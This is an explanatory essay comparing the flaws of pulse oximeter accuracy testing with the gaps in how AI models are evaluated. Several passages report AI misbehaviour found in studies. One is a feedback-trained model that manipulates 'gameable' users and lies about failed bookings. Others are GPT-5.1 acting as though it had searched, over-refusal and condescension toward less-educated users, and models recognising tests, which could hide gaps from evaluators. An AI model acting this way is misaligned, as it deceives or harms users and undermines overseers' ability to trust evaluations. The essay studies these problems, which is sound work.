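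Movement alone can make an oximeter fail an accuracy test it would otherwise pass. Giuliano, Bilkovski and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative analysis of signal accuracy of three SpO2 monitors*, asked 14 volunteers to clench, tap and rub with one hand while keeping the other still. With movement, ARMS rose from 1.79% to 3.19% for a Masimo oximeter, from 2.40% to 4.15% for a Nellcor and from 1.88% to 2.45% for a GE. Only two of the volunteers had dark skin, too few to show whether movement affects readings more in people with dark skin.

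Warming changes the strength of the signal. Oximeters report this strength as the perfusion index, which is the pulsing part of the infrared signal as a percentage of the steady part. If infrared light varies by 2% with each heartbeat, the index is 2. Researchers commonly treat an index below 1 as low. Cold, shock and drugs that narrow blood vessels can reduce the index. As the pulse weakens, noise makes up more of what the detector picks up.

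In *Thermal intervention improves pulse oximetry accuracy in critically ill patients*, Karlsson, Olsson Lindstrand and colleagues (2026) put a heating pad on the wrist and forearm of 46 intensive care patients whose perfusion index, a measure of pulse signal strength, was below 1. After 15 minutes, the median index had risen from 0.56 to 3.59. The oximeters read 4.09 points too high on average before warming, and the average error afterwards was zero.

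The size of that improvement is doubtful. Before warming, the oximeters showed close to 100%, the top of their scale, while true saturation averaged 96%, so the study doesn't show how warming would affect readings in a patient with hypoxemia. It also had no comparison group of unwarmed patients, and only one patient had dark skin. But the result suggests that an oximeter can look accurate on a warmed hand and be several points off on the same hand when cold.

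Michael Lipnick and colleagues objected to warming in a 2025 *JAMA* article, reprinted in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. They say the practice is widely used and suggest that it may help explain why oximeters do better in manufacturers' tests than in independent laboratories or in patients. They add that, according to some data, warming could even mask differences between skin tones. That would happen if the error in dark skin appeared mainly when blood flow was weak, because warming would then remove the error from the test but not from ordinary use.

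### Dark skin and low blood flow together

The main evidence for such a combined effect comes from Gudelunas and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), in *Low Perfusion and Missed Diagnosis of Hypoxemia by Pulse Oximetry*. They ran desaturation studies on 146 healthy volunteers, of whom 25 had light skin, 78 medium and 43 dark on the Fitzpatrick scale. Using two oximeters common in hospitals, a Nellcor N-595 and a Masimo Radical 7, they collected 9,763 pairs of readings at steady saturations between 68 and 100%.

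The researchers counted a missed diagnosis when the oximeter showed 92 to 96% and true saturation was below 88%, the same definition as in the 2020 Michigan study. When blood flow was low (a perfusion index below 1), the miss rate was 1.1% in light skin, 8.2% in medium skin and 21.1% in dark skin. In light-skinned volunteers, readings that were too high were associated only with low blood flow. In the other two groups, the error grew as blood flow weakened and as oxygen fell. Age and sex made no difference.

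At higher blood flow, miss rates were similar for dark and lighter skin, according to an editor's note in Lei's *Pulse Oximetry’s Color Bias* (2024). The note doesn't give the percentages. The table assumes a miss rate of 1% at good blood flow and rounds the measured rates at poor flow.

| Chance of a missed diagnosis | Good blood flow | Poor blood flow |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 1% | 1% |
| Dark skin | 1% | 21% |

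Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one factor depends on the other. Poor blood flow adds nothing in light skin and 20 points in dark skin. A test on warm hands covers only the left column and shows no difference between skin tones. A test of poor blood flow in light-skinned people covers only the top row and shows no effect of blood flow. Both results would be correct, but together they would suggest that the oximeter is safe for everyone.

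Because of the interaction, the gap between groups also depends on the setting. In a clinic where 5% of patients have poor blood flow, the oximeter in the table would miss 1% of cases in light skin and 2% in dark skin. In an intensive care unit where 50% of patients have poor blood flow, it would miss 1% in light skin and 11% in dark skin.

A test can find a failure this large with few cases if they are dark-skinned people with poor blood flow. Distinguishing a 21% failure rate from a 1% rate takes about 35 independent cases in each group, by the sample size formula used earlier. But if one in ten of the 38 darkest-skinned volunteers in the FDA's proposed study had poor blood flow despite the warm laboratory, only about four could show the problem.

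### A manufacturer's contrary result

Masimo employees found no such interaction in their own data. In *Racial effects on masimo pulse oximetry*, Sharma, Barker and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed a desaturation study of 39 Black and 36 White volunteers. The table gives the average error of the company's oximeter in percentage points.

| Bias | Perfusion index above 1 | Perfusion index 1 or below |
|---|---|---|
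| White volunteers | −0.12 | +0.91 |
| Black volunteers | −0.26 | +0.19 |

Low blood flow raised readings by about 1 point in White volunteers and by less than half a point in Black volunteers, the opposite of the pattern expected from the UCSF study. None of the readings at low blood flow met the definition of a missed diagnosis.

Sharma and colleagues criticize the preprint of the UCSF study for testing discontinued devices and for placing Masimo sensors on both fingers and ears. They credit their own result to better signal processing and to the company calibrating its oximeters on nearly equal numbers of people with dark and light skin. The choice of device clearly affects the results. In the UCSF study, at low blood flow in dark skin, the Masimo missed 30.2% and the Nellcor 7.9%, so the combined figure of 21.1% is not accurate for either device.

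However, the Masimo data include few readings from the conditions where the problem would appear. The protocol included warming the volunteers' arms or torsos, and nobody cooled them, so only 624 of the 7,183 pairs were taken at low blood flow. Only 12 Black volunteers had pairs with both low blood flow and a true saturation below 90%. If one in five people like them were prone to the error, a group of 12 would include no one prone to it about 7% of the time. So the two studies don't settle whether current oximeters have the same fault as older ones. A manufacturer could settle this for its own device by testing enough dark-skinned volunteers with cold hands.

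### Tests that separate the two factors

FDA's proposed rules don't require that test. The 2025 draft recommends checking for skin-tone effects in healthy volunteers. For oximeters labeled for use at low blood flow, one method it recommends is testing with a bench simulator, a machine that feeds the oximeter an artificial pulse, with the signal set to about 0.3%. A manufacturer could follow both recommendations without testing dark skin and low blood flow together. The draft also notes that such simulators may not reproduce every physiological and optical factor and are unsuitable for evaluating SpO2 accuracy.

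*Identifying performance differences between two pulse oximetry systems* supports that warning. It used a simulator to compare oximeters under conditions like those of sick newborns and found no correlation between signal strength and error, but Gudelunas and colleagues found one in people. A simulator can weaken the pulse without reproducing whatever happens when a weak pulse passes through pigmented skin.

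Laboratories can also create low blood flow in a person. In a separate group of 14 volunteers, Giuliano and colleagues put each person's left arm in an ice bath for up to an hour while the right arm stayed warm. But the group included too few of the people at risk, since only two volunteers had dark skin. To spare the volunteers an arterial catheter, the researchers used an oximeter on the warm hand as the reference. If pigment made the readings on both hands 2 points too high, the comparison would show no error. Most approval tests do not include low blood flow. At UCSF, low blood flow and movement are additional tests that some sponsors request.

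The draft does ask manufacturers to report the range of signal strengths in their study and how they obtained it. That would reveal warming but not prevent it. Results tables can also omit the test conditions. FDA's *Performance Evaluation of Pulse Oximeters Taking into Consideration Skin Pigmentation* (2024) tabulated the UCSF miss rates without noting that they were for low blood flow, so a reader could take 21.1% as the miss rate for dark skin in general.

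The same FDA document suggests that an oximeter could show a number only when the signal is strong enough. A blank screen would then replace some falsely reassuring readings, so the nurse would at least know to check another way. Blank screens would probably be more common among the patients with dark skin and poor circulation who now get the wrong readings, so a manufacturer would have to report blank screens by group too.

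### Good answers, poor results

AI models also do better in tests that remove the difficulties of use. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured the difference in a study released in 2025 as *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* and later published in *Nature Medicine*. Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios and agreed on the conditions that might explain each one and the right next step, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to one of four groups. Three groups each used one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever source they would normally turn to at home.

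| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using one of the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People using a model did no better than the control group on either measure. In the transcripts, some users left out important symptoms, which a written test case would have included. Others received a correct suggestion among several and didn't adopt it. GPT-4o mentioned at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice the share of users who named one in their final answers.

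A developer that tested only the model's knowledge would therefore have seen a nearly perfect score for a product that didn't help its users. Scores on medical exam questions didn't predict the users' results either. The study's main results pool all participants, so they don't show whether the gap between test and use was larger for older people, people with less education or people writing in a second language.

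The three models date from 2024, and much stronger ones have replaced them. A newer model may be better at asking for a missing symptom or making the urgent advice stand out, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. But more knowledge alone wouldn't close the gap, because the older models already identified conditions in almost every complete scenario.

OpenAI's health service, a newer product, has also had trouble judging medical urgency. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 sets of circumstances. It recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. In borderline cases, its advice shifted when the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. The patient's race and gender had no significant effect,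 but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Because the cases were scripted, the results don't include any further loss of accuracy when real patients describe their problems badly.

### Simulated users and real ones

Bean and colleagues also gave their scenarios to simulated users, which developers often rely on. The simulated users identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and the simulated users' results didn't predict where people would fail. Simulated users have the whole scenario in their instructions and tend to answer questions fully, while a person may not know which symptom matters.

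*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) found a similar problem outside medicine. It compared the accuracy of two models working alone on 396 benchmark questions with the accuracy of people who answered the same questions with the models' help. The models' own accuracy was a poor predictor of their users' accuracy. When the researchers trained simulated users on some of the conversations with real people, the correlation between simulated and real results rose by more than 20 points on new questions.

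It matters whether those people include every group, because simulated users resemble some groups more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria who completed customer service tasks with an AI agent. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the user. Speakers of African American English had less success with the agent than speakers of standard American English, and the gap widened with age. The simulated users represented speakers of African American English and Indian English least accurately.

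Much as with oximeters, the test is least informative about the people the product serves worst. But the study used shopping tasks, so it doesn't show whether simulated users are equally misleading about safety.

### Long conversations

In many evaluations, a model receives one complete question and gives one answer, but people often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split complete instructions into pieces and gave them to 15 models over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39% across six kinds of task. The models' best results declined only slightly, but their results became much less consistent. Models often guessed at missing details early and kept to those guesses after the user had supplied the details. The users were simulated and the tasks included coding and mathematics, so the study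 provides little evidence about safety or particular groups.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can also become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violated its safeguards. Two months later, the company estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations.

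Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% on single prompts about suicide and self-harm but 60% on whole conversations, which suggests that the problem hasn't disappeared. Part of the gap arises because a longer conversation has more chances to go wrong. If each reply had an independent 99.3% chance of being acceptable, a conversation of ten replies would pass about 93% of the time. The rest of the gap must come from harder scenarios, stricter grading or the effect of the conversation itself, and the published rates don't show how much each contributes.

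Conversation length is a test condition, and people in distress may be more likely to have long conversations. If they are, they would encounter weakened safeguards more often than other users, even if length weakened the safeguards equally for everyone. To find out whether length also weakens the safeguards more for people in distress, a developer would have to test distressed and other users in both short and long conversations and report all four results.

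### Misspelled messages and saved memories

Test prompts are usually tidier than real messages. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical content. It added typing errors and extra spaces, made the tone more hesitant or dramatic, and changed or removed references to gender. Four models, including GPT-4, then judged what care the patient needed. The altered messages made the models 7 to 9% more likely to recommend that patients look after themselves at home.

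When messages were altered, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients and were more likely to advise them to stay at home, even after the researchers had removed explicit signs of gender. A test using only tidy messages would understate both the average error and the gap between women and men. People with limited English or little experience of computers are more likely to write untidy messages, but the study imitated their style rather than recruiting them.

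Test conversations also tend to start with no history, whereas a chatbot with a memory feature may have a lot of information about its user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and tested models with and without that history. A memory profile, a summary of stored information about the user, tended to produce the largest increases in flattering or excessive agreement. Agreement rose by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added history was artificial.

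The study of memory profiles included 38 people, too few to compare groups, so it can't show whether the effect is larger for vulnerable users. Custom instructions, the standing requests that users write, might have a similar effect. A user who asks for blunt answers without warnings is using a different product from the one the developer tested, and the study doesn't measure that difference.

### Teenagers

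In November 2025, the nonprofit Common Sense Media and Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm lab published a risk assessment of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. The chatbots often responded appropriately to short messages that openly mentioned suicide or self-harm. They performed much worse in longer conversations that resembled how teenagers talk, and missed warning signs that the user mentioned in passing across several messages.

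This combines a vulnerable group with a realistic condition, the part of the two-by-two table that tests usually leave empty. But the assessment didn't run matching conversations with adults, so its results can't show whether the chatbots failed teenagers in particular or anyone who revealed distress gradually. Adults playing teenagers may also write differently from a real 14-year-old. For younger children, who may not understand that a confident answer can be wrong, well-chosen test questions are an even weaker substitute for observing how they use the model.

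### The case for controlled tests

Controlled tests are still used for good reasons. An anesthesiologist can hold a healthy volunteer at a saturation of 75% for a minute, but it would be unethical to do that to a sick patient just for a test. For this reason, Karlsson and colleagues measured their patients only at normal or near-normal saturations. Every manufacturer can also follow the same procedure, so a difference between two oximeters' results is less likely to come from differences between the people they were tested on.

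Hospital studies have trouble collecting the readings that matter most, those at low oxygen saturation. Lipnick and colleagues point out that stable hypoxemia is rare in well-resourced hospitals because staff treat it. FDA defends laboratory tests partly by arguing that they are likely to cover a wider range of saturations than patient data.

The same arguments apply to AI. A developer can't recruit people in a suicidal crisis to find out whether an unreleased model makes them worse, and a random sample of conversations would include few from such people. The developer can also give two models identical prompts to see whether a change to the model altered its behavior, whereas real users would ask each model different things.

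Lipnick and colleagues propose making laboratory studies more like clinical conditions, as a practical alternative to trials in patients. For oximeters, this could mean testing enough people of every skin tone with their hands unwarmed or cooled. AI developers could likewise keep the control of a scripted test while adding spelling mistakes, saved memories and details that users reveal gradually, and vary these separately for each group.

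Testing the combinations takes more data. If cases are divided evenly, detecting an interaction takes four times as many cases as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups, because the estimate of the interaction has four times the variance for the same total number of cases. Developers would therefore have to pick a few combinations to test, such as teenagers in long conversations.

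### What real use adds

Studies of real users can include conditions that nobody thought to script, and can measure effects on the person as well as the model's output. Fang and colleagues (2025) at MIT and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks, in a randomized study that varied the kind of conversation and whether the model replied in speech or text. People who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others also tended to report more loneliness. A set of single prompts could not have measured how much people used the chatbot or how lonely they were. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the reverse.

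Replaying old conversations is a cheaper and safer compromise. *Sidestepping Evaluation Awareness and Anticipating Misalignment with Production Evaluations*, published by OpenAI in December 2025, describes a method that takes real ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, removes identifying details, and has a new model rewrite the final answer. The prompts keep their original vagueness, errors and history, and the model is less likely to recognize them as a test. The method revealed that GPT-5.1 habitually used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched, a behavior nobody had written a test for.

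The method still can't show how the user would have reacted to the new answer. If the new model asks a distressed person a question that the old one didn't, the recording contains no reply to that question. Replays also overrepresent people who kept using the earlier model and agreed to share their data. People who gave up after two confusing answers leave only short conversations to replay, and those who found the product unusable in their language may not appear at all.

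## AI models that respond to who is asking

Skin pigment changes the light that reaches an oximeter's detector, but the device doesn't infer anything about the wearer. It would give the same reading for any two fingers with the same optical properties. A language model works from text, and a few sentences can indicate a user's education, age, nationality, politics or mood, any of which can change the model's answer.

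AI models can fail in a way that oximeters can't. A model may be able to answer a question correctly and still give some people a wrong answer or none at all.

### Worse answers for some biographies

*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions preceded by a short biography of the user. The biographies varied the user's education, fluency in English and country of origin. There were 1,000 science exam questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions. Each model also answered the questions without a biography.

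One part of the study used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar wording but different levels of education. The table shows the share of science questions each model answered correctly.

| Model | No biography | US, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, more educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
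| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian user but by less than 1 point for the more educated one. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, although it fell by 2 to 3 points for less educated users in another part of the study. Llama's accuracy fell with every biography, and it fell further for the more educated American than for the less educated one. Its errors seem to come more from irrelevant text in the prompt than from the user's level of education.

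Refusals also lowered Claude's score, because the researchers counted only correct answers. Across both sets of questions, Claude refused 3.6% of the time with no biography, 3.0% for less educated Americans, 3.8% for more educated foreigners and 10.9% for less educated foreigners. For example, Claude declined to tell a user from a Russian village when ovulation usually occurs, but answered the same question when there was no biography. Testing education and nationality separately would have missed the increase, because only the combination raised the refusal rate.

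When the researchers read the refusals, they found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users and in under 1% of its replies to highly educated ones. In some replies, Claude imitated the user's broken English or wrote as if it lived in the village. Claude may have mistaken the biography for a role to play, so the fault may have been partly confusion rather than a judgment about the user, but the user still didn't get an answer.

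The biographies were also caricatures, as Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge. Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot by describing their village, fishing and lack of schooling. The results show that these 2024 models could respond to such cues, but the results are weak evidence of how often real users got worse answers.

### Refusals, politics and football

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) studied guardrails, the restrictions that make a model refuse certain requests. The researchers sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which the free version of ChatGPT used at the time. Each request followed a short introduction from an imaginary user. Some requests asked for restricted information, such as how people cheat on tests. Others asked for an argument or policy proposal from the political left or right. The table shows how often the model refused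 the political requests.

| | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning request | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning request | 68% | 40% |

The model was more likely to refuse a request that conflicted with the user's stated politics. If half the requests leaned left and half leaned right, the model would refuse 56% of all requests from conservatives and 58% from liberals. A developer could publish separate results for the two groups without revealing the pattern.

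Refusals also differed among users who didn't state their politics. The model refused restricted information more often to women than to men, and more often to Asian American users than to those from other ethnic groups. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team 5 to 10% more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles, depending on the type of request. The more conservative a team's real fans were, the more the refusals resembled those given to openly conservative users (a correlation of 0.42).

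These refusal rates don't apply to ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only requests that the model sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Each group also consisted of just five people invented by GPT-3.5. When the researchers compared two sets of five for the same ethnic group, refusal rates for restricted information differed significantly. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity on those refusals may therefore come from details of the biographies. Refusal rates for political requests did not differ significantly between sets.

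### Evidence from newer models

GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old, and newer results are mixed. *Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) added a sentence about the user to factual questions that have one right answer. On trivia questions, an unrelated description of the user cut the accuracy of the older Claude Sonnet 3 from 87.6% to 60.0%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's accuracy fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%, and DeepSeek-R1's didn't change. But Sonnet 3.5's accuracy on biomedical questions fell from 53.2% to 44.1%.

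The researchers examined 2,000 answers that were right in one condition and wrong in the other. The models often claimed not to know something they had answered correctly without the description, or objected that the question was unrelated to the user's background. In one case, a user described as a skilled safecracker asked which country's parliament is called the Vouli (Greece), and the model refused to help with illegal activities.

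*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) found 706 prompts that models completed for some stated identities and refused for others. This number alone doesn't show that identity caused the refusals, because a model that refuses a prompt 20% of the time whoever is asking will produce both a refusal and an answer in six attempts about 74% of the time. The stronger evidence is that refusal rates on these prompts differed between users labeled Black and users labeled White by far more than chance would explain.

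*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports the main contrary result. The study tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on written medical cases in which only the patient's stated race and sex, or name, changed. The models rated the patient's pain and decided on opioid treatment. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences between patients was significant. In 50 cases written by clinicians, all but one of 238 differences in pain rating were shown to be smaller than a quarter point on a ten-point scale.

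The choice of model mattered far more. Depending on the model and its settings, the same White male patient received the higher opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses.

This is good evidence that those models don't rate pain differently by race or sex in short written cases. The evidence on opioids is weaker, because the first part of the study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points. The study also varied the patient in the case, not the person asking, and it required answers in a fixed format that couldn't show condescension. None of these studies tested the strongest models now available, so the size of any such effect in those models is unknown.

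### How training for approval can single out a minority

The differences described so far may be accidents of training data or safety training. Developers can also create such a difference by training a model to win its users' approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama 3 8B and simulated users who rated its answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

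In one setting, the model acted as a therapist for users tempted by something harmful, such as drugs or violence. Most users gave good ratings to sound advice. A minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", gave good ratings when the model encouraged the harmful behavior. Background notes on these users implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. This also happened when the notes didn't describe the minority as gullible.

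A model can learn this behavior without anyone intending harm. Its answers vary at random, so it occasionally encourages a user to do something harmful. Most users give that answer a thumbs-down, but those who are gameable give it a thumbs-up. Training makes highly rated answers more likely in similar conversations. If the text contains some clue to which users are gameable, the model learns to give encouragement when that clue appears, and each round of training strengthens the association.

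The table gives an invented example of the incentive. It shows the share of answers that get a thumbs-up under three ways of behaving.

| The model's behavior | Other users (98%) | Gameable users (2%) | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 80% | 20% | 78.8% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only gameable users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Encouraging only the gameable users gets the highest approval, so training reinforces it. A developer who tracked overall approval would see it rise by 1.4 points and might consider the new model an improvement.

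The example depends on the model having information about the person rating it. A paid rater usually judges answers without revealing much about themselves, so the model can learn tricks that work on raters in general but can't tailor them to one person. Users reveal information about themselves as they talk, and a memory feature also gives the model access to what they wrote in earlier conversations.

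Training on real users' reactions can also teach a model odd habits. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to earn "Love" reactions, which users had often given to affectionate farewells. In the most strongly trained version, the share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated the word over and over. The habit was harmless, but it shows that training on real reactions can reward a surface feature instead of a better answer.

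### When the model can't tell users apart

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied what happens when the text gives little clue to what a user wants. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They then showed it 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Other forum members had judged half of the posters to be at fault.

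Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault posters that they weren't in the wrong. For every 10 percentage points added to the share of validation-seeking users in training, that figure rose by 3 to 4 points. The increase was about 11 points for at-fault posters who asked the model to say if they were wrong, only slightly less than the 13 points for those who made no request.

When users stated their goals during training, the model mostly learned to treat users differently depending on those goals. It endorsed validation-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and endorsed other at-fault posters less often than it had before training.

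Training a model to win users' approval can therefore harm a minority of them or lower standards for everyone, depending partly on how much the text reveals about the user. As OpenAI described it, its sycophantic update to GPT-4o was closer to lowering standards for everyone. Both experiments used simulated users and fairly small models, so they show that training can have these effects, but not that any product on sale targets vulnerable people.

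### Why a random sample would miss it

Suppose a model encourages harmful behavior in 80% of conversations where a gameable user describes a temptation. If 2% of users are gameable and 1% of conversations involve such a temptation, the failure occurs in one in 6,250 conversations. A random sample of 2,000 conversations would contain no examples 73% of the time.

The prompts in many test sets contain no information about the user. If a harmful behavior depends on a cue that never appears in the test, adding more prompts will not reveal it. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on their trained models. The therapy model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original model.

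Attempted fixes could also make the problem harder to see. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as much as 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behavior in the therapy setting. But it improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. In another setting, the model learned to lie to users about failed bookings. When the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of booking.

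Standard tests also missed the general lowering of standards in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, but for a different reason. A random sample would include plenty of affected users, but testers can't tell whether reassurance is deserved unless they know who was at fault. Comparing validation-seekers with other users wouldn't reveal the problem either, because both groups received more undeserved reassurance.

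### Harm, adaptation and noise

Some differences in how a model responds to users are desirable. Akpinar and colleagues argue that a model may adjust its wording and complexity to the user but should keep the facts the same. On trivia questions, Claude Sonnet 3.5 used simpler language and more examples for users with the lowest reading level, and its accuracy was nearly the same for them (92.5%) as for advanced readers (92.6%). On graduate-level science questions, however, its accuracy was 48.5% for users with the lowest reading level and 53.8% for advanced readers.

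The content should sometimes differ too. Children and adults often need different doses of medicine, and a developer may reasonably apply stricter rules to minors on subjects such as drugs or sex. Even a justified rule can go too far, for instance if it stops a teenager from learning how ovulation works. Testers can make these judgments easier to check by writing down which differences are acceptable, and why, before they see the results.

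*Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) proposes separating content from style within the product. Its system removes personal details that don't bear on the question, produces an answer, and then adapts the style to the user. The paper found that personal details changed which answer Llama 3.3 70B gave without distorting its knowledge, so removing them could recover correct answers. The system might also remove something important, such as a history of anorexia that makes ordinary diet advice dangerous.

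Other differences are noise, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Before interpreting any effect of race or sex, Young and Matthews measured how often the answer changed when they changed only the seed, a number that fixes a model's random choices. They call this rate the noise floor.

One model, Ministral 3, changed its decision on whether to recommend a strong opioid in 17.1% of pairs where the prompts were identical and only the seed differed. When the patient's identity also differed, the decision changed in 18.8% of pairs. A tester who reported only the second figure could claim that race and sex altered nearly one decision in five, although almost all of those changes would have happened anyway.

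Using the same seed for both patients removes much of the noise. With this method, Ministral's decision changed in only 7.6% of pairs. Testers also need to check the direction of the changes. If half favor one group and half favor the other, the model is unreliable but not biased on average.

### The paired-prompt test

Testers usually look for these differences with a paired-prompt test, as OpenAI did with users' names. The tester picks a request that deserves the same answer whoever is asking, changes only a cue to the user's identity, and runs each version several times to see whether the answers differ more between versions than between runs of the same version. This can expose behavior that random sampling misses, because the tester chooses which cues to include.

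It is difficult to signal a user's demographic group without changing anything else. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) compared several cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*. They tested GPT-5.2 and two smaller models, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for health, salary or legal advice. To indicate that a user was Black, they stated it in a memory note, gave a name such as Tyrone, rewrote the request in African American English, or added an earlier conversation with a Black user.

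Different cues to a user's race often led to opposite conclusions. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, one cue showed the model favoring Black users while another showed it favoring White users, by more than chance would explain. A tester who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues about a third of the time. Answers to Black and White users with the same kind of cue were also more alike (a correlation of about 0.98) than answers to one group with different kinds of cue (0.66).

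Models don't detect every cue equally well. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time from an explicit label, 9.7% from dialect and less than 2% from earlier conversations. Cues also carry information other than race. Earlier conversations make a prompt longer and more complex, while the dialect version had simpler sentences. The small model OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black. Dialect still produced larger differences between groups in OLMo 2 than in the other two models, because OLMo 2 was responding to the wording without classifying the user.

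When a test describes the user with a short biography, a worse answer is hard to interpret. If the person left school early, likes fishing and repairs old cars, testers can't tell which detail mattered. Even a name can mislead. One model in Young and Matthews' study rated patients' pain an average of 0.13 points higher than that of Greg Baker, a White man, but only 0.01 points higher than that of Todd Walsh, also a White man. If Greg Baker had been the only comparison, the effect of one name could have been mistaken for a difference between groups.

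Artificial cues add to the uncertainty. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared six kinds of cue and found that conversation histories written by people led to different conclusions than names or explicit statements did. It warns that very explicit cues may exaggerate how much a model adapts to its users. In the earlier research on African American English, by contrast, explicit statements of race hid a bias that dialect revealed. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting the result for each, because averaging across cues could cancel out real differences.

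A paired test can also find no difference because the task prevents one from appearing. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in each case, and two of the four models copied it every time. Race and sex couldn't affect a copied number, so the researchers removed the ratings before the main study.

### When a model recognizes a test

A test result is also misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for signs of this recognition in the internal activity of six models. A simple classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones using this activity, scoring above 0.7 for every model, where chance is 0.5. The activity contains information about whether a prompt resembles a test, but this alone doesn't show that the information affects the models' behavior.

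Larger models appear to be better at recognizing when they are being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), they also rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context. Removing obvious signs of a test, such as multiple-choice options, may therefore do little to disguise it from the largest models.

Paired prompts may be especially easy to recognize as tests. Few real users begin a question about overtime pay by stating their race and sex, but prompts in fairness tests often begin this way. A model that recognized the test could answer both versions equally well, hiding a gap that real users would encounter.

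It is uncertain how much models change their behavior when they recognize a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

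Researchers have had some success countering the effect. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it would with real users. That method requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers of commercial models usually lack. Williams and colleagues suggest checking for the targeting they found by inspecting a model's answers to the kinds of conversation it was trained on, which usually only the developer can do. Those conversations contain the cues the model learned.

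## After release: complaint reports, regulators and rules

Once an oximeter is on sale, hospitals use it on far more people than any manufacturer could test, which gives them a chance to find errors that the desaturation study missed. But everyday use produces very few true values to compare the readings with, so the error in darker skin drew little attention for decades.

### A wrong reading that looks right

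Suppose an oximeter shows 94% for a patient whose true saturation is 87%. The nurse sees an acceptable number, writes it down and moves on. Only an arterial blood sample would reveal the error, and the 94% reading is a reason not to take one. If the oximeter showed 80% in a patient who looked well, the nurse would try another finger or device. Staff therefore tend to catch readings that are too low and miss the more dangerous ones that are too high.

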